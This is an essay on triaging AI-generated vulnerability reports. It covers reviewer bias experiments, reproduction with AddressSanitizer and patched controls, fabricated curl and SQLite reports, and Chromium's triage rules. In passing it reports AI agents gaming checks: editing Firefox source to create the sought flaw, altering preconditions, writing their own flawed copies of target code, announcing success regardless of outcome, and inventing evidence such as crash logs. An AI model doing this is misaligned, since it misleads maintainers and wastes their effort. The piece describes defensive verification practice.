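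Each condition had only 24 reviews, which Tufano and colleagues warn may have been too few to detect some effects. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, and most of the planted problems concerned code quality rather than security. No reviewers were told that the same list came from a colleague, so we can't tell whether they deferred to the machine or would have anchored on any list they saw first, including a human's.

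*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) reports an earlier experiment on how a human reviewer's comment affects the next reviewer. In it, 85 developers each looked for bugs in one of two short code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a previous reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers expected these developers to find the second bug of that type more often and to overlook the bug of the other type.

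In one of two code changes, a visible comment about one bug made developers much more likely to find a second bug of the same type. Both bugs in that change were missing checks for an empty value passed into a function, which reviewers seldom look for because they assume the caller has checked. Of the developers who saw the comment, 13 of 21 found the second bug, compared with 2 of 17 who saw no comment. In the other change, the comment concerned an ordinary logic error in an unusual case. The second error was found by 10 of 22 developers with the comment and 8 of 25 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comment didn't significantly reduce the number of developers who found the other type of bug in either change. Spadini and colleagues conclude that visible comments remind reviewers of bugs they neglect and don't distract them from other bugs.

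That would help triage, since a report about the caption function might prompt a maintainer to check the photographer's name as well. But the evidence that comments don't distract reviewers is weak. In the first change, 14 of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the other bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't see it. With groups this small, the comment could have had no effect or a serious one. Every comment was also correct, so the experiment did not test whether a wrong comment misleads people.

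The difference between the two experiments may come from how complete the earlier review looked. Reviewers who see a single comment can easily tell that most of the code still needs reading, but a list of nine issues can look like a complete review. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### When the machine's verdict is wrong

No published experiment appears to measure these biases in people triaging AI-written vulnerability reports. In the related area of AI-written code changes, the survey-based study *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias among reviewers as a subject that still needs controlled and field studies.

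The closest experiment concerns phishing emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups and had each analyst sort 25 real emails into malicious and not malicious. The first group worked without AI. The second saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdict on each email with a short reason, and was told that 80 percent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95 percent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The third received the emails in the order the agent had chosen but knew nothing about the agent.

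The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue, marking one harmless email as malicious and one malicious email as harmless. Analysts who saw the malicious email marked as harmless missed it 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for analysts without AI. Of those who saw the harmless email marked as malicious, 54 percent wrongly called it malicious, which was not significantly different from the 48 percent of analysts without AI who did so. Analysts also spent about 50 percent longer on malicious emails when they could see the agent's verdicts. They seem to have investigated the emails the agent flagged and checked the others less carefully.

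Whether that counts as bias depends on how much worse it is to miss an attack than to raise a false alarm. Of the 20 emails in each queue that carried a "not malicious" verdict, 19 were harmless. Bono's percentages imply that analysts without AI got about 6.8 of those 20 wrong, mostly by raising false alarms, while analysts who saw the verdicts got about 3.1 wrong. Trusting the "not malicious" verdicts therefore more than halved their errors but nearly tripled the chance of missing an attack. That was worthwhile unless missing an attack is more than about 14 times as bad as raising a false alarm. The trial's scoring treated malicious emails as four times as important. For a flaw in a widely used library, where a false alarm takes up an hour or so of an engineer's time and a miss may expose every user, the ratio could be far above 14.

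The verdicts may not explain the whole 29-point gap. The agent's order put the wrongly cleared email somewhere after the fifth position, while the group without AI saw its emails in random order, so tiredness or a run of harmless messages could have contributed. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. A phishing email also takes about a minute to judge, while a vulnerability report can take days and often comes with something the reviewer can run.

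*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to vulnerability triage but did not test for bias. A rule-based program found the possible flaws, and a language model only explained them. In a preliminary study, 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots whether each reported flaw was real. They preferred the model's explanations to an ordinary tool's messages, rating their clarity at 4.45 out of 6 against 3.45, but did not judge the flaws significantly more accurately. The explanations' fixed format sometimes led the model to describe false alarms as real vulnerabilities. In a later experiment, 24 people used two versions of the explaining tool, and their accuracy was again indistinguishable between the two. Johnson and colleagues call that result uninformative, which is fair for a sample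 this small.

### The effect of an AI label

Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss good work because an AI produced it. Surveys can't settle whether they do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked reviewers about code changes written by humans and by AI, but the changes they had in mind may also have differed in quality and risk, so the paper does not attribute the differences in their answers to AI authorship. Testing for this bias requires an experiment that presents the same work to reviewers and changes only whether it is labeled as human or AI.

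In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers change their choice of patch (a code change meant to fix a vulnerability) when told who wrote it. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals. In each of four rounds, participants read about a real vulnerability in a Java program and chose the better of two patches. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a human had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them change their choice. Language models had written all the patches, and all of them fixed the vulnerability. After excluding people who withheld consent or failed attention checks, the researchers had 93 participants and 372 decisions.

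Most participants kept the patch they had chosen after hearing who wrote it. They abandoned it in 32 of 186 cases (17.2 percent) when they heard that a language model had written it, and in 12 of 186 (6.5 percent) when they heard that a human had. The second rate shows how often people change their minds when given a second look and no reason to distrust the author, so the AI label accounts for about 11 of the 17 percentage points.

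The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label. This may mean experience protects against the prejudice, but 28 cases are too few to tell. If professionals had the same 17.2 percent chance of abandoning an AI-labelled patch as the whole group, and each decision were independent, they would still switch in two or fewer of 28 cases about 12 percent of the time. Earlier work suggests the opposite. In experiments by Ryan and colleagues, which Iannone and colleagues summarise, novice programmers were more willing to adopt automatically generated fixes, and experts preferred human-written ones.

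This experiment also tested patches, not vulnerability reports. Participants who switched lost nothing because both fixes worked, whereas a maintainer who rejects a true report because of its label leaves a flaw in place. But the label may have influenced participants more than it would influence maintainers, because participants could not run the patches or look at the surrounding code, while maintainers can often test a report.

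Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, found no such penalty in a much larger group of professionals. At Microsoft, 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly varied labels for the author's rank (the most junior level or "Principal") and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. The junior label lowered their ratings of the code's quality, readability and security. The effect was small, about 0.15 on a standardised scale for the code as a whole, and the label didn't change how many comments the engineers left.

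Three earlier studies that Butler and colleagues set out to test did find a penalty for using AI. In one, at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9 percent less competent, but the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. Familiarity with AI may explain both results, although Butler and colleagues did not check whether every participant had noticed the AI label. The label also described a human who had used AI as a tool. Reviewers have more grounds for suspicion when a model finds the vulnerability and writes the report, and the person who sends it may not understand it.

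Asking reviewers whether a label influenced them is not a reliable check. After Iannone and colleagues revealed the supposed authors, more than 70 percent of the explanations they collected from participants did not mention authorship, yet some of those participants switched patches. Butler and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which every programmer looked at the authors' profile pictures but only 2 percent reported doing so.

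### Reputation and outcomes in bug bounties

Evidence about real vulnerability reports is observational. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports and found 259 pairs with very similar text and the same type of weakness but different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation score had the better outcome in 155 pairs (59.9 percent), and the reporter with the lower score did in 25.5 percent. The scores were equal in the other 14.7 percent. Excluding those ties, the reporter with the higher reputation had the better outcome about 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

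Zheng and colleagues suggest that reputation may influence reviewers, but outcomes also influence reputation. HackerOne adds 7 points to a reporter's score when a program resolves the report, adds nothing when the program marks it informative, and deducts 5 points if it is marked not applicable or 10 if it is marked spam. Suppose two newcomers with 40 points each send equally good reports, and a triager tosses a coin to decide which to resolve and which to mark informative. Their public profiles now show 47 and 40 points. Anyone comparing those profiles would find that the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome, even though the triager ignored reputation.

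Reports with similar text can also differ in merit. One of the published pairs concerns clickjacking, in which an attacker's page tricks people into clicking on a hidden copy of another site. A reporter with 8,342 reputation points sent such a report to Palo Alto Software, which fixed the problem. A reporter with 44 points sent a nearly identical one to Kubernetes, which marked it informative because an attacker could not use it to change anything sensitive. The verdicts may differ because the two programs have different threat models. Experienced reporters may also choose better targets, or attach a more convincing video that a comparison of texts would miss. The researchers also scored missing reputations as zero, which could put an experienced reporter at the bottom of the scale.

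A second analysis seems closer to a test of leniency, but its result could arise without any. Zheng and colleagues trained a language model to predict from a report's text whether reviewers would accept it. Among the reports it predicted they would reject, reviewers had accepted 59 percent of those from high-reputation reporters and 31 percent of those from low-reputation reporters. The published error rates imply that reviewers accepted about 93 percent of all reports from the high-reputation group and 79 percent from the low-reputation group. If all those verdicts were correct, and the model predicted rejection for 4.4 percent of valid reports and 42.5 percent of invalid ones in both groups, as it did on the test reports overall, reviewers would still have accepted about 58 percent of the predicted rejections from the high-reputation group and 28 percent from the low-reputation group.

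| Per 1,000 reports | High reputation | Low reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 930 | 790 |
| Valid reports the model rejects | 41 | 35 |
| Invalid reports the model rejects | 30 | 89 |
| Valid share of the model's rejections | 58% | 28% |

Assuming reviewers made no mistakes, the calculation gives 58 and 28 percent, close to the figures that Zheng and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that reviewers were fair, since favouritism could explain some of the difference between 93 and 79 percent. Testing for favouritism would take an experiment like the one at Microsoft, in which triagers at one program receive the same report under different names.

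### When a reporter's record should count

A reporter's record is evidence about their next report, and ignoring it would waste reviewers' time. Suppose 60 percent of one reporter's past findings were real and 5 percent of another's, and both send the caption report. Suppose also that the maintainer has only a plausible description, which is twice as likely to accompany a real flaw as a false one. The odds calculation then gives a 75 percent probability that the first reporter's finding is real and about 10 percent for the second's, so it is sensible to open the first reporter's report first.

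Then the maintainer runs the doctored photo through the special build, and the build halts. With the earlier likelihood ratio of 700, both probabilities rise above 98 percent. The difference in records now barely matters, and a maintainer who still confirms one finding and rejects the other is biased. Maintainers can reasonably use a record to choose which report to open first and how long to spend on one that nobody can test, but they should not use it to decide whether a working demonstration counts.

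A reporter's record is also only as reliable as the verdicts in it. If a maintainer closed six of a reporter's ten submissions unread and rejected the other four after checking them properly, the record looks like ten failures but contains evidence of only four. When reviewers give a well-known reporter the benefit of the doubt, the resulting acceptances improve that reporter's reputation, and the next reviewer may treat the improved record as independent support.

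The track record also has to cover the same kind of claim as the one under review. Finding many flaws in websites doesn't show that someone can recognise a memory error in C. A person or model can be reliable about what the code does but not about whether it breaks a security rule, as Stenberg found with recent reports to curl. Track records also go out of date when a reporter changes models.

A reviewer has no track record for a stranger and has to rely on expectations about a group, such as "people who send AI-written reports". Low expectations of such a group can have a sound basis. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a study in which Steenhoek and colleagues watched 17 professional developers use an AI tool that flagged vulnerabilities in their own code, and only 18 percent of its alerts were useful without significant problems. But members of a group can differ greatly from its average.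 People who send AI-written reports include both those who paste a chatbot's guess into an email and those who reproduce a flaw that a recent model found. Good writing used to help separate careful reporters from careless ones, as *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes, but models now write well whether or not the flaw exists.

Expectations based on seniority can combine a fair use of group averages with an unfair one. In more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62 percent lower odds of meeting strong resistance than junior engineers. Better code may explain some of that gap. Butler and colleagues ran an experiment in which the code was identical, and they estimate from it that bias could account for roughly a third of the gap, although they offer the figure only as an order of magnitude.

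Maintainers can shut out newcomers even if they use reporters' track records only to decide which reports to review first. If the queue never empties, maintainers may never reach the lowest-ranked reports, and the people who submitted those can't build a track record. They can avoid this by checking a few randomly chosen low-ranked reports each week, which would also show whether the ranking is reliable enough to use.

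## Reproducing the flaw

A model can write a convincing account of the caption overflow whether or not the overflow exists. The reviewer therefore opens the doctored photo in the special build. Whether the build halts depends on the library's code, not on how well the report is written.

Running an attack can also correct a reviewer's reasoning about the code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic's model found in the operating system FreeBSD. The code copies data from a network packet into a space with 96 bytes left, but its only length check allows almost 400. Someone reading the source might have judged the flaw impossible to exploit, because compilers often place a "canary" beside such a space, a value that an overflow would overwrite and that the program checks before leaving the function.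 But FreeBSD's compiler setting adds canaries only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and this function used an array of integers. The researchers noticed the missing canary only because the model had tried to write a working attack and succeeded.

### The procedure

A reviewer can test the caption report in six steps.

1. Fix the exact version. The overflow may exist in version 2.3 of the library and not in 2.4, so the reviewer tests the release that the report names, and asks the reporter if it names none.

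2. Build that version from the official source on a clean system. A copy that comes with the report may contain changes. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, AI agents hunting for bugs sometimes edited the browser's source to create the flaw they were looking for, according to Vo (2026), in *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos*.

3. Write down what result would count. For the caption flaw, it could be "the oracle reports a write past the end of the 64-byte space, in the caption function". Without this step, a reviewer who expects a flaw can accept any crash, hang or odd output as the one in the report.

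4. Run the proof of concept in isolation, on a virtual machine or in a container with no passwords or private files. The input comes from a stranger and may be malicious. A fresh environment also removes leftovers from earlier tests that could cause a crash of their own.

5. Let the oracle decide. The reviewer records the oracle's output and ignores any message that the proof of concept prints about its own success.

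6. Run the same input on a version without the flaw, as a control. It should run normally there.

*AnyPoC* (2026), a system that automatically tests AI bug reports, includes several of these steps. One AI agent writes the proof of concept and a second checks it, because the first may invent its results. The checker first reads the report and identifies the signal that a real bug would produce. It then copies the files into a fresh workspace and runs them again. In one example, the expected signal was an error from a tool that detects undefined behaviour (operations whose results the C language does not define). The checker tried several settings, never saw the error, and rejected the proof of concept.

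The control rules out the most alternative explanations. For a known flaw, the natural control is the version with the official fix. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects, runs each proof of concept on the versions before and after the fix. *CyberBinGym* (2026) accepts an input only if the oracle reports the expected failure in the vulnerable build and the patched build doesn't fail.

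A new finding has no official fix, so the reviewer has to make one. For the caption function, the fix is one added line that rejects lengths above 64. If the photo halts the original library but not the altered copy, the missing check is very probably the cause. Some reports include a proposed patch, which saves the reviewer this work. The Firefox team told Anthropic that three things made its reports easy to trust: candidate patches, detailed proofs of concept, and minimal test cases, which contain only what is needed to trigger the bug.

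If the patched build halts too, the finding may still be true. The input may have triggered something unrelated, or the patch may be incomplete, so the reviewer has to compare where the two builds halted. Running inputs on patched software has uncovered both incomplete fixes and new flaws in CyberGym's projects.

A control works best if whoever writes the proof of concept can't tune the input to it. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) includes the instructions given to an AI agent. The agent can test inputs on the vulnerable program any number of times, but the fixed version is secret, and only the one input it declares to be its best counts towards the score. An agent with access to both versions could search for any input that they handle differently, including one affected by a change unrelated to the flaw.

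### How AddressSanitizer detects memory errors

For memory errors, the usual oracle is AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a C or C++ program while compiling it. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*, explain the design. The tool keeps a record, called shadow memory, of which bytes the program may use. Each shadow byte covers eight bytes of the program's memory. A value of 0 means that the program may use all eight, a value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many from the start, and a negative value means that it may use none. Finding the right shadow byte takes one short calculation:

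$$\text{shadow address} = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{address}}{8} \right\rfloor + \text{offset}$$

The offset is fixed for each type of system. Before each read or write in the program, the compiler inserts code that looks up the shadow byte and halts the program if the access is forbidden.

The tool also surrounds each reserved space with forbidden strips of memory called redzones. The 64 bytes reserved for the caption have eight shadow bytes, all 0, and the shadow bytes after them are negative. If the library copies the 200-byte caption one byte at a time, the first 64 writes pass. The 65th would land in the redzone, so the program halts and prints where the write happened and where the program had reserved the memory. If the space were 60 bytes long, its last shadow byte would be 4 and the program would halt at the 61st write.

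AddressSanitizer also detects use after free, in which a program frees memory and then keeps using it. The tool marks freed memory as inaccessible and quarantines it for a while, because a late access could look valid if the memory had already been reallocated.

A halt by AddressSanitizer is very strong evidence of a memory error. According to its current manual, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the tool "does not produce false alarms", except in an additional check on containers, which are data structures such as resizable lists. That check can raise a false alarm when the developer compiled only part of the program with AddressSanitizer. A reviewer can avoid this by compiling everything with the tool or switching that check off.

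If the tool doesn't halt the program, that is weaker evidence, because the tool can miss real errors. The caption copy can't skip the redzone, since it writes every byte in order. But a single byte written 500 places past the end may land inside another space that the shadow memory marks as valid. The tool can also miss a use after free if the program has since reserved and returned so much memory that the quarantine has released the old space.

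### The 112 Firefox bugs

Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had sent 112 bugs to Firefox after testing its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and that all were true positives. They credit AddressSanitizer, which can "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". Ease of checking ranks third among their four reasons for concentrating on memory bugs. The first two are that most critical software is written in languages that allow memory errors, and that the errors left in heavily audited code are hard enough to find to be a good test of a model. The fourth is the team's experience with such bugs.

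According to Anthropic, the work began when the model reported a use-after-free bug after twenty minutes of exploring Firefox's JavaScript engine. One researcher reproduced it in a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox release, and two colleagues then confirmed it. By the time they filed the report, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each item by hand.

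The perfect score covers only the reports that remained after testing. The model could check its guesses by running them, and a guess that produced no crash gave Anthropic nothing to send. We can therefore learn little from the score about how often the model was right when it first suspected a flaw. The error rate for such reports could also be slightly above zero. If 2.6 percent of them were false and the errors were independent, there would still be about one chance in twenty of seeing no mistakes in 112 reports.

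Not all 112 reports described vulnerabilities in Firefox. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) gives the number of security flaws as 22, about a fifth of the reports. The crashes showed whether the behaviour occurred, but Mozilla still had to decide whether it broke a security rule.

Mozilla's later work suggests that "perfectly" was slightly too strong. Its engineers built a system around Claude Mythos Preview, which identified 271 security bugs that they fixed in Firefox 150. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that they saw fewer than 15 false positives, or at most about 5 percent of the total. Most arose because the agent had changed a precondition, for example by switching on a setting meant for testing or by using a private programming interface.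 In these cases AddressSanitizer correctly detected memory errors, but the browser was set up in a way that no ordinary user's would be.

### Proofs of concept that succeed for the wrong reason

Suppose the photo library's loader rejects every file with a caption longer than 64 bytes before it calls the caption function. A reporter writes a small program that skips the loader and calls the function directly with 200 bytes. The version is right, the build is clean, and AddressSanitizer halts the program in the caption function, as the reviewer predicted. With the patch applied, the program runs normally because the added check stops the copy. The test passes all six steps, but no photo can cause the overflow.

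To rule this out, the reviewer has to insist on an input that an attacker could supply. For the caption flaw, that input is a photo file, which the reviewer opens in a program that people really use. An attacker must also be able to arrange anything else the proof of concept needs, such as a special setting or a direct call.

Some legitimate tests do alter the program. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how the company tests escapes from the browser's sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox displays web pages. Such a test assumes that the attacker has already taken over the sandboxed process through another flaw, so the model may rewrite Firefox's code as long as the rewritten code runs only inside that process. In another Mozilla case, the test intercepted the browser's network lookups to imitate a malicious server. Both changes stand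 in for something the attacker is supposed to control, whereas a direct call to the caption function gives the attacker a power that nobody outside the program has.

A crash can also come from the test program. Suppose the reporter's program reserves only 32 bytes, passes the library a size of 64, and requests the caption. The library writes past the end of the reserved space, and AddressSanitizer reports the error in the library's function. A reviewer who reads only that line would blame the library. But the patched copy also halts, because a check for 64 bytes doesn't protect a space of 32. The output also shows that the reporter's own code reserved the memory.

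For flaws other than memory errors, a proof of concept often has to judge its own success, and AI models have got this wrong in more ways. *PoC-Gym* (2026) examined failed attempts by language models to write working proofs of concept. One attempt was meant to demonstrate a known flaw in plexus-archiver, a Java library that unpacks archives. The flaw lets a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. The model wrote its own unpacking routine with the same flaw and attacked that, so the result did not involve the real library. Other attempts reported success regardless of what had happened, or used a function as its designers intended and presented the normal result as an attack.

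| What is wrong with the proof of concept | On the vulnerable build | On the patched build | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test program misstates the size of its own space | Halts | Halts | The control |
| It announces success whatever happens | "Success" | "Success" | The control, or an oracle outside the test |
| It contains its own flawed copy of the code | "Success" | "Success" | The control |
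| It relies on an edited copy of the library | Runs normally, if the reviewer built it from official source | Runs normally | The clean build |
| It calls an internal function that no attacker can reach | Halts | Runs normally | Tracing the path from the attacker's input |

Automatic filters catch most of these tricks. *SmartPoC* (2025) tests reported flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). It screens out proofs of concept that redefine key functions or bypass the normal path, although its developers say subtler changes may still get through. A language model inserts checks into the contract, but the result of running it determines whether the flaw is confirmed. Experts agreed with about 98 percent of the flaws the system confirmed on each of two test sets.

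### Flaws without a ready oracle

AddressSanitizer works because no C program should touch memory outside the spaces it has reserved. Other flaws break rules that are specific to one program. If a photo-sharing site shows a private album to the wrong person, nothing crashes, and the server performs the same operations as when it shows the album to its owner. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers only memory errors for this reason, and lists logic flaws, injection, concurrency bugs and web security problems among the flaws that need other oracles. Carlini and colleagues say they also lose their near-perfect way of validating findings when Mythos Preview reports a logic flaw.

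Before running anything, the reviewer then has to write down the rule that should hold. For the album, it could be "a user whom the owner has not invited can't obtain any photo in a private album". The reviewer creates two accounts, uses the first to upload a photo with a random string in its caption, and uses the second to send the request described in the report. If the reply contains the string, the second user has obtained the photo. The first account should be able to fetch the same photo, which shows that the server works and the string is there to find. On a copy of the site with the fix, the second account should get nothing.

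The random string matters because neither the model nor the proof of concept can guess it. *Antiproof* (2026) automates this idea. Its oracle creates a challenge inside the test system, an AI agent attacks the system over the network, and the oracle accepts the attack only if the system's resulting state solves the challenge. An agent that only prints "success" or writes its own imitation of the target fails this check. One oracle can work for many flaws that give an attacker the same ability, such as reading a secret file.

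Some flaws in cryptography allow a similar test. For example, a library may be supposed to reject any website certificate that a trusted authority has not signed. The reviewer signs a certificate with an unrelated key, follows the steps in the report and sees whether the library accepts it. The reviewer also tries a correctly signed certificate as a control, because a library that rejects everything would otherwise look secure. Rules such as "Nobody without the key can learn anything about the message" are harder to test because they cover every possible attacker. Even many failed attacks would not prove that such a rule holds, though one successful decryption without the key would disprove it.

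Writing the rule brings the reviewer's expectations back in. If the site's designers intended anyone with a link to be able to see an album, for example, the test would report a feature as a flaw. The reviewer should take the rule from the project's documentation, or ask the maintainers, before seeing the result. If the rule is still mistaken, anyone who reads the test can at least see it. Antiproof's developers review each oracle both by hand and with AI agents, because a badly written oracle would give the wrong verdict on every finding that depended on it.

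### Invented evidence

On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user submitted a report to curl titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025). It claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by declaring that two data streams depended on each other. The report appeared complete. It named the tested version, 8.13.0, and included a modified server, a launch script and a session from gdb, a program for inspecting crashes. The session showed a crash in a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, with one processor register supposedly holding the value 0x4141414141414141. That value is the letter A repeated eight times, a well-known sign that an attacker's data has overwritten memory.

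Ars Technica's *open source project curl is sick of users submitting ai slop vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a report that cited a nonexistent function. Curl's team also found that the patch for the malicious server didn't apply to the latest versions of the tool it was meant to modify. When asked about this, the submitter answered questions nobody had asked, such as what a cyclic dependency is, and never sent a working patch. The team closed the report and published it as an example. It seems to be the report that Stenberg recalls as entirely made up.

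The gdb session came from the same source as the claim, although it looked like the result of an experiment. A model trained on thousands of real crash reports can produce the row of As as easily as the sentence saying that memory was corrupted. The report labelled the session "Expected Output". A reviewer who treated the crash log as separate evidence would have counted the same unsupported assertion twice.

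Invented reports have also reached the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In late July 2026, dozens of advisories appeared in a new GitHub repository, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database library. Several had CVE numbers and were rated critical. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog checked them and concluded that 54 of 55 were completely fabricated. The other described a real bug but had unverified catalogue data.

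Berger details six of the SQLite advisories. JFrog downloaded the official source, checked out the versions listed in the advisories, compiled them in isolated containers and ran each proof of concept, unchanged, with AddressSanitizer. None produced a memory error. Three ran as ordinary database queries, and the database rejected the other three as malformed before they reached the code in question.

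Those last three runs are almost no evidence of whether the flaws exist, since a malformed query would fail in the same way on a vulnerable database. The source code gave much better evidence. One advisory placed its flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had 2,706 lines in that version. Two relied on functions that the developers added only in later versions. Another listed its flaw as fixed in version 3.51.3, but the file it cited was identical in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3. A report must first describe the code correctly. These did not, and a reviewer could have found that out in minutes without running anything.

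JFrog also noted that a text detector had classified the advisories as AI-generated, but this is poor evidence of fabrication because people also use models to write up real flaws. Berger doesn't describe how the company checked the other 49 advisories, so less published detail supports the figure of 54 than the verdict on the six.

The CVE numbers added no evidence either. Berger points out that no step in the system requires a proof of concept or a reproduction. SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE, which had issued the numbers, never contacted the developers. Coopersmith (2026) notes in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch soon after JFrog published its analysis. Hipp advised readers that they could probably assume any new CVE against SQLite was fake. This was reasonable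 that week, but a reviewer who kept assuming it would dismiss the next real CVE.

### Chrome's rules for AI reports

Chromium, the open-source project on which Google's Chrome browser is based, has turned such experience into written rules. Its *Shepherding AI Reports* tells triagers to start with the checks that take the least effort. They skim for the core of the bug and skip the prose about its impact. They check that any CVE numbers and other references are genuine, and look at the proof of concept without running it yet. If the report includes a stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed, they compare it with the source code. They analyze a report in detail only if it has a simple, plausible proof of concept or a trace that looks valid.

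The guide is especially firm that triagers should never accept an explanation alone as proof that an attacker's data can reach the faulty code, because models "will invent, and then plausibly lie about" the path. It also warns about proofs of concept that call functions not normally exposed to attackers, and about reports that show how someone could call a function unsafely without showing that Chromium ever does so.

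Most of these rules require something a reviewer can check against the code. The guide's list of signs that an AI wrote the report also includes heavy use of emojis, long explanations and large numbers of reports from one person. These signs have little to do with whether the flaw exists. Chromium says that AI authorship doesn't make a report invalid, but it lets triagers give such reports lower priority than well-written human ones. A poorly written report of a real flaw may therefore wait longer than it should.

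Triagers should also treat a plausible trace only as a reason to test the report, since the invented curl report included a crash log. The guide tells triagers not to believe that a flaw is reachable unless the report contains a proof of concept or an AddressSanitizer trace, and a hasty reader could take this to mean that a trace is enough.

Under Chromium's *Security Shepherd*, a more general guide, triagers also close a report that is "probably valid" if it lacks something critical, such as the proof of concept, and note what is missing. A closed report therefore doesn't mean that anyone concluded that the flaw didn't exist.

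### When the flaw does not appear

Suppose the maintainer puts the probability of the caption flaw at 0.67 after reading the report, and that a real overflow would halt the build in 70 percent of attempts. A run without a halt lowers the probability only to about 0.38, because 30 percent of attempts would not halt the build even if the overflow were real. A halt multiplies the odds by 700, while a run without one divides them by a little over 3.

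For many real flaws, a failed run is even weaker evidence. Some flaws appear only when two parts of a program act in a particular order within a fraction of a second. One of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla published appears only if the test sends the browser thousands of certificate hashes, which lengthens the time in which the error can occur. If such a flaw appears in 5 percent of attempts, one failed run lowers the probability that the flaw is real from 0.67 to about 0.66. It takes about 60 failed runs to bring it below 0.1. A reviewer who makes that many attempts should run the control as many times, since a rare fault in the test setup also has 60 chances to occur.

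Repeating a test doesn't help if the configuration is wrong. *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026), which curl published in June, describes a real use after free that occurs only if an application sets one of two very rarely used options, then resets the connection's settings, and then closes it. A million ordinary downloads might not trigger it, but an AddressSanitizer build reports the error once the three steps happen in order. Like the fake report of 2025, this one concerned dependencies between streams, so a maintainer who remembered the fake had a reason to expect another.

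Another common reason that attempts to reproduce a flaw fail is too little effort. Vo describes a 15-year-old Firefox flaw in the code for the legend element of web pages. Mozilla's agent triggered it only on the fourteenth try. A human reviewer with a long queue would probably have stopped well before that.

How soon reviewers stop trying to reproduce a flaw depends partly on what they expect. Suppose a real flaw appears in 10 percent of attempts. A maintainer who doubts the report tries once and closes it, while one who believes the report tries up to fourteen times. The doubter has a 10 percent chance of seeing the flaw, and the believer has about a 77 percent chance. Both use the same oracle and read its output correctly, but their verdicts still depend on their beliefs. Expectations also affect the verdict when the proof of concept has a small mistake, such as a wrong file name. The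 believer corrects it and carries on, whereas the doubter takes it as a sign that the report is false.

Reviewers can reduce this effect by choosing the number of attempts and the settings before they begin. They should also check that the input reached the code in question, for example by having the program print a message when the caption function starts. If the message never appears, the run did not test that code. Chromium tells its triagers to ask for a minimal proof of concept and repeatable steps before trying to reproduce a flaw, which leaves them fewer details to get wrong.

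A verdict of "invalid" implies that the question is settled. "No halt in 20 attempts on version 2.3 with default settings; the photo reached the caption function" is more accurate, and it lets someone who receives a similar report a month later start with the settings that nobody has tried.

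## Deciding whether a real bug is a vulnerability, and how severe

Suppose the special build halts on the doctored photo and the patched copy does not. The photo library's two maintainers agree that the library writes past the end of its 64 bytes. One calls this a critical vulnerability, because people routinely open photos from strangers. The other calls it an ordinary bug, because every application they know of rejects long captions before passing a photo to the library. They disagree about who might attack the library and what the project has promised to protect. Running the photo again can't settle either question, because the special build is an oracle only for memory errors.

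Reviewers' expectations can affect their judgment of a bug's security impact more than their judgment of whether it reproduces. In reproduction, a halt was 700 times as likely with a real overflow as without one, which was strong enough evidence for a believer and a doubter to agree that the overflow was real. No evidence that strong exists for the claim that an overflow matters. The reviewer has to imagine an attack and guess how often its conditions would arise, and a person who already thinks the flaw is serious will find such an attack easier to imagine.

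### Five "confirmed" findings in curl

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg describes how curl's security team reviewed the five "confirmed" findings from the May 2026 Mythos Preview scan. According to the scan report's note on method, copies of the model read the source files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate by rereading the source. A finding was therefore "confirmed" if this second reading supported the first.

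The team spent some hours on the five findings and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. It judged another to be "just a bug". The other three were about shortcomings that curl's programming documentation already describes, and Stenberg counts them as false positives.

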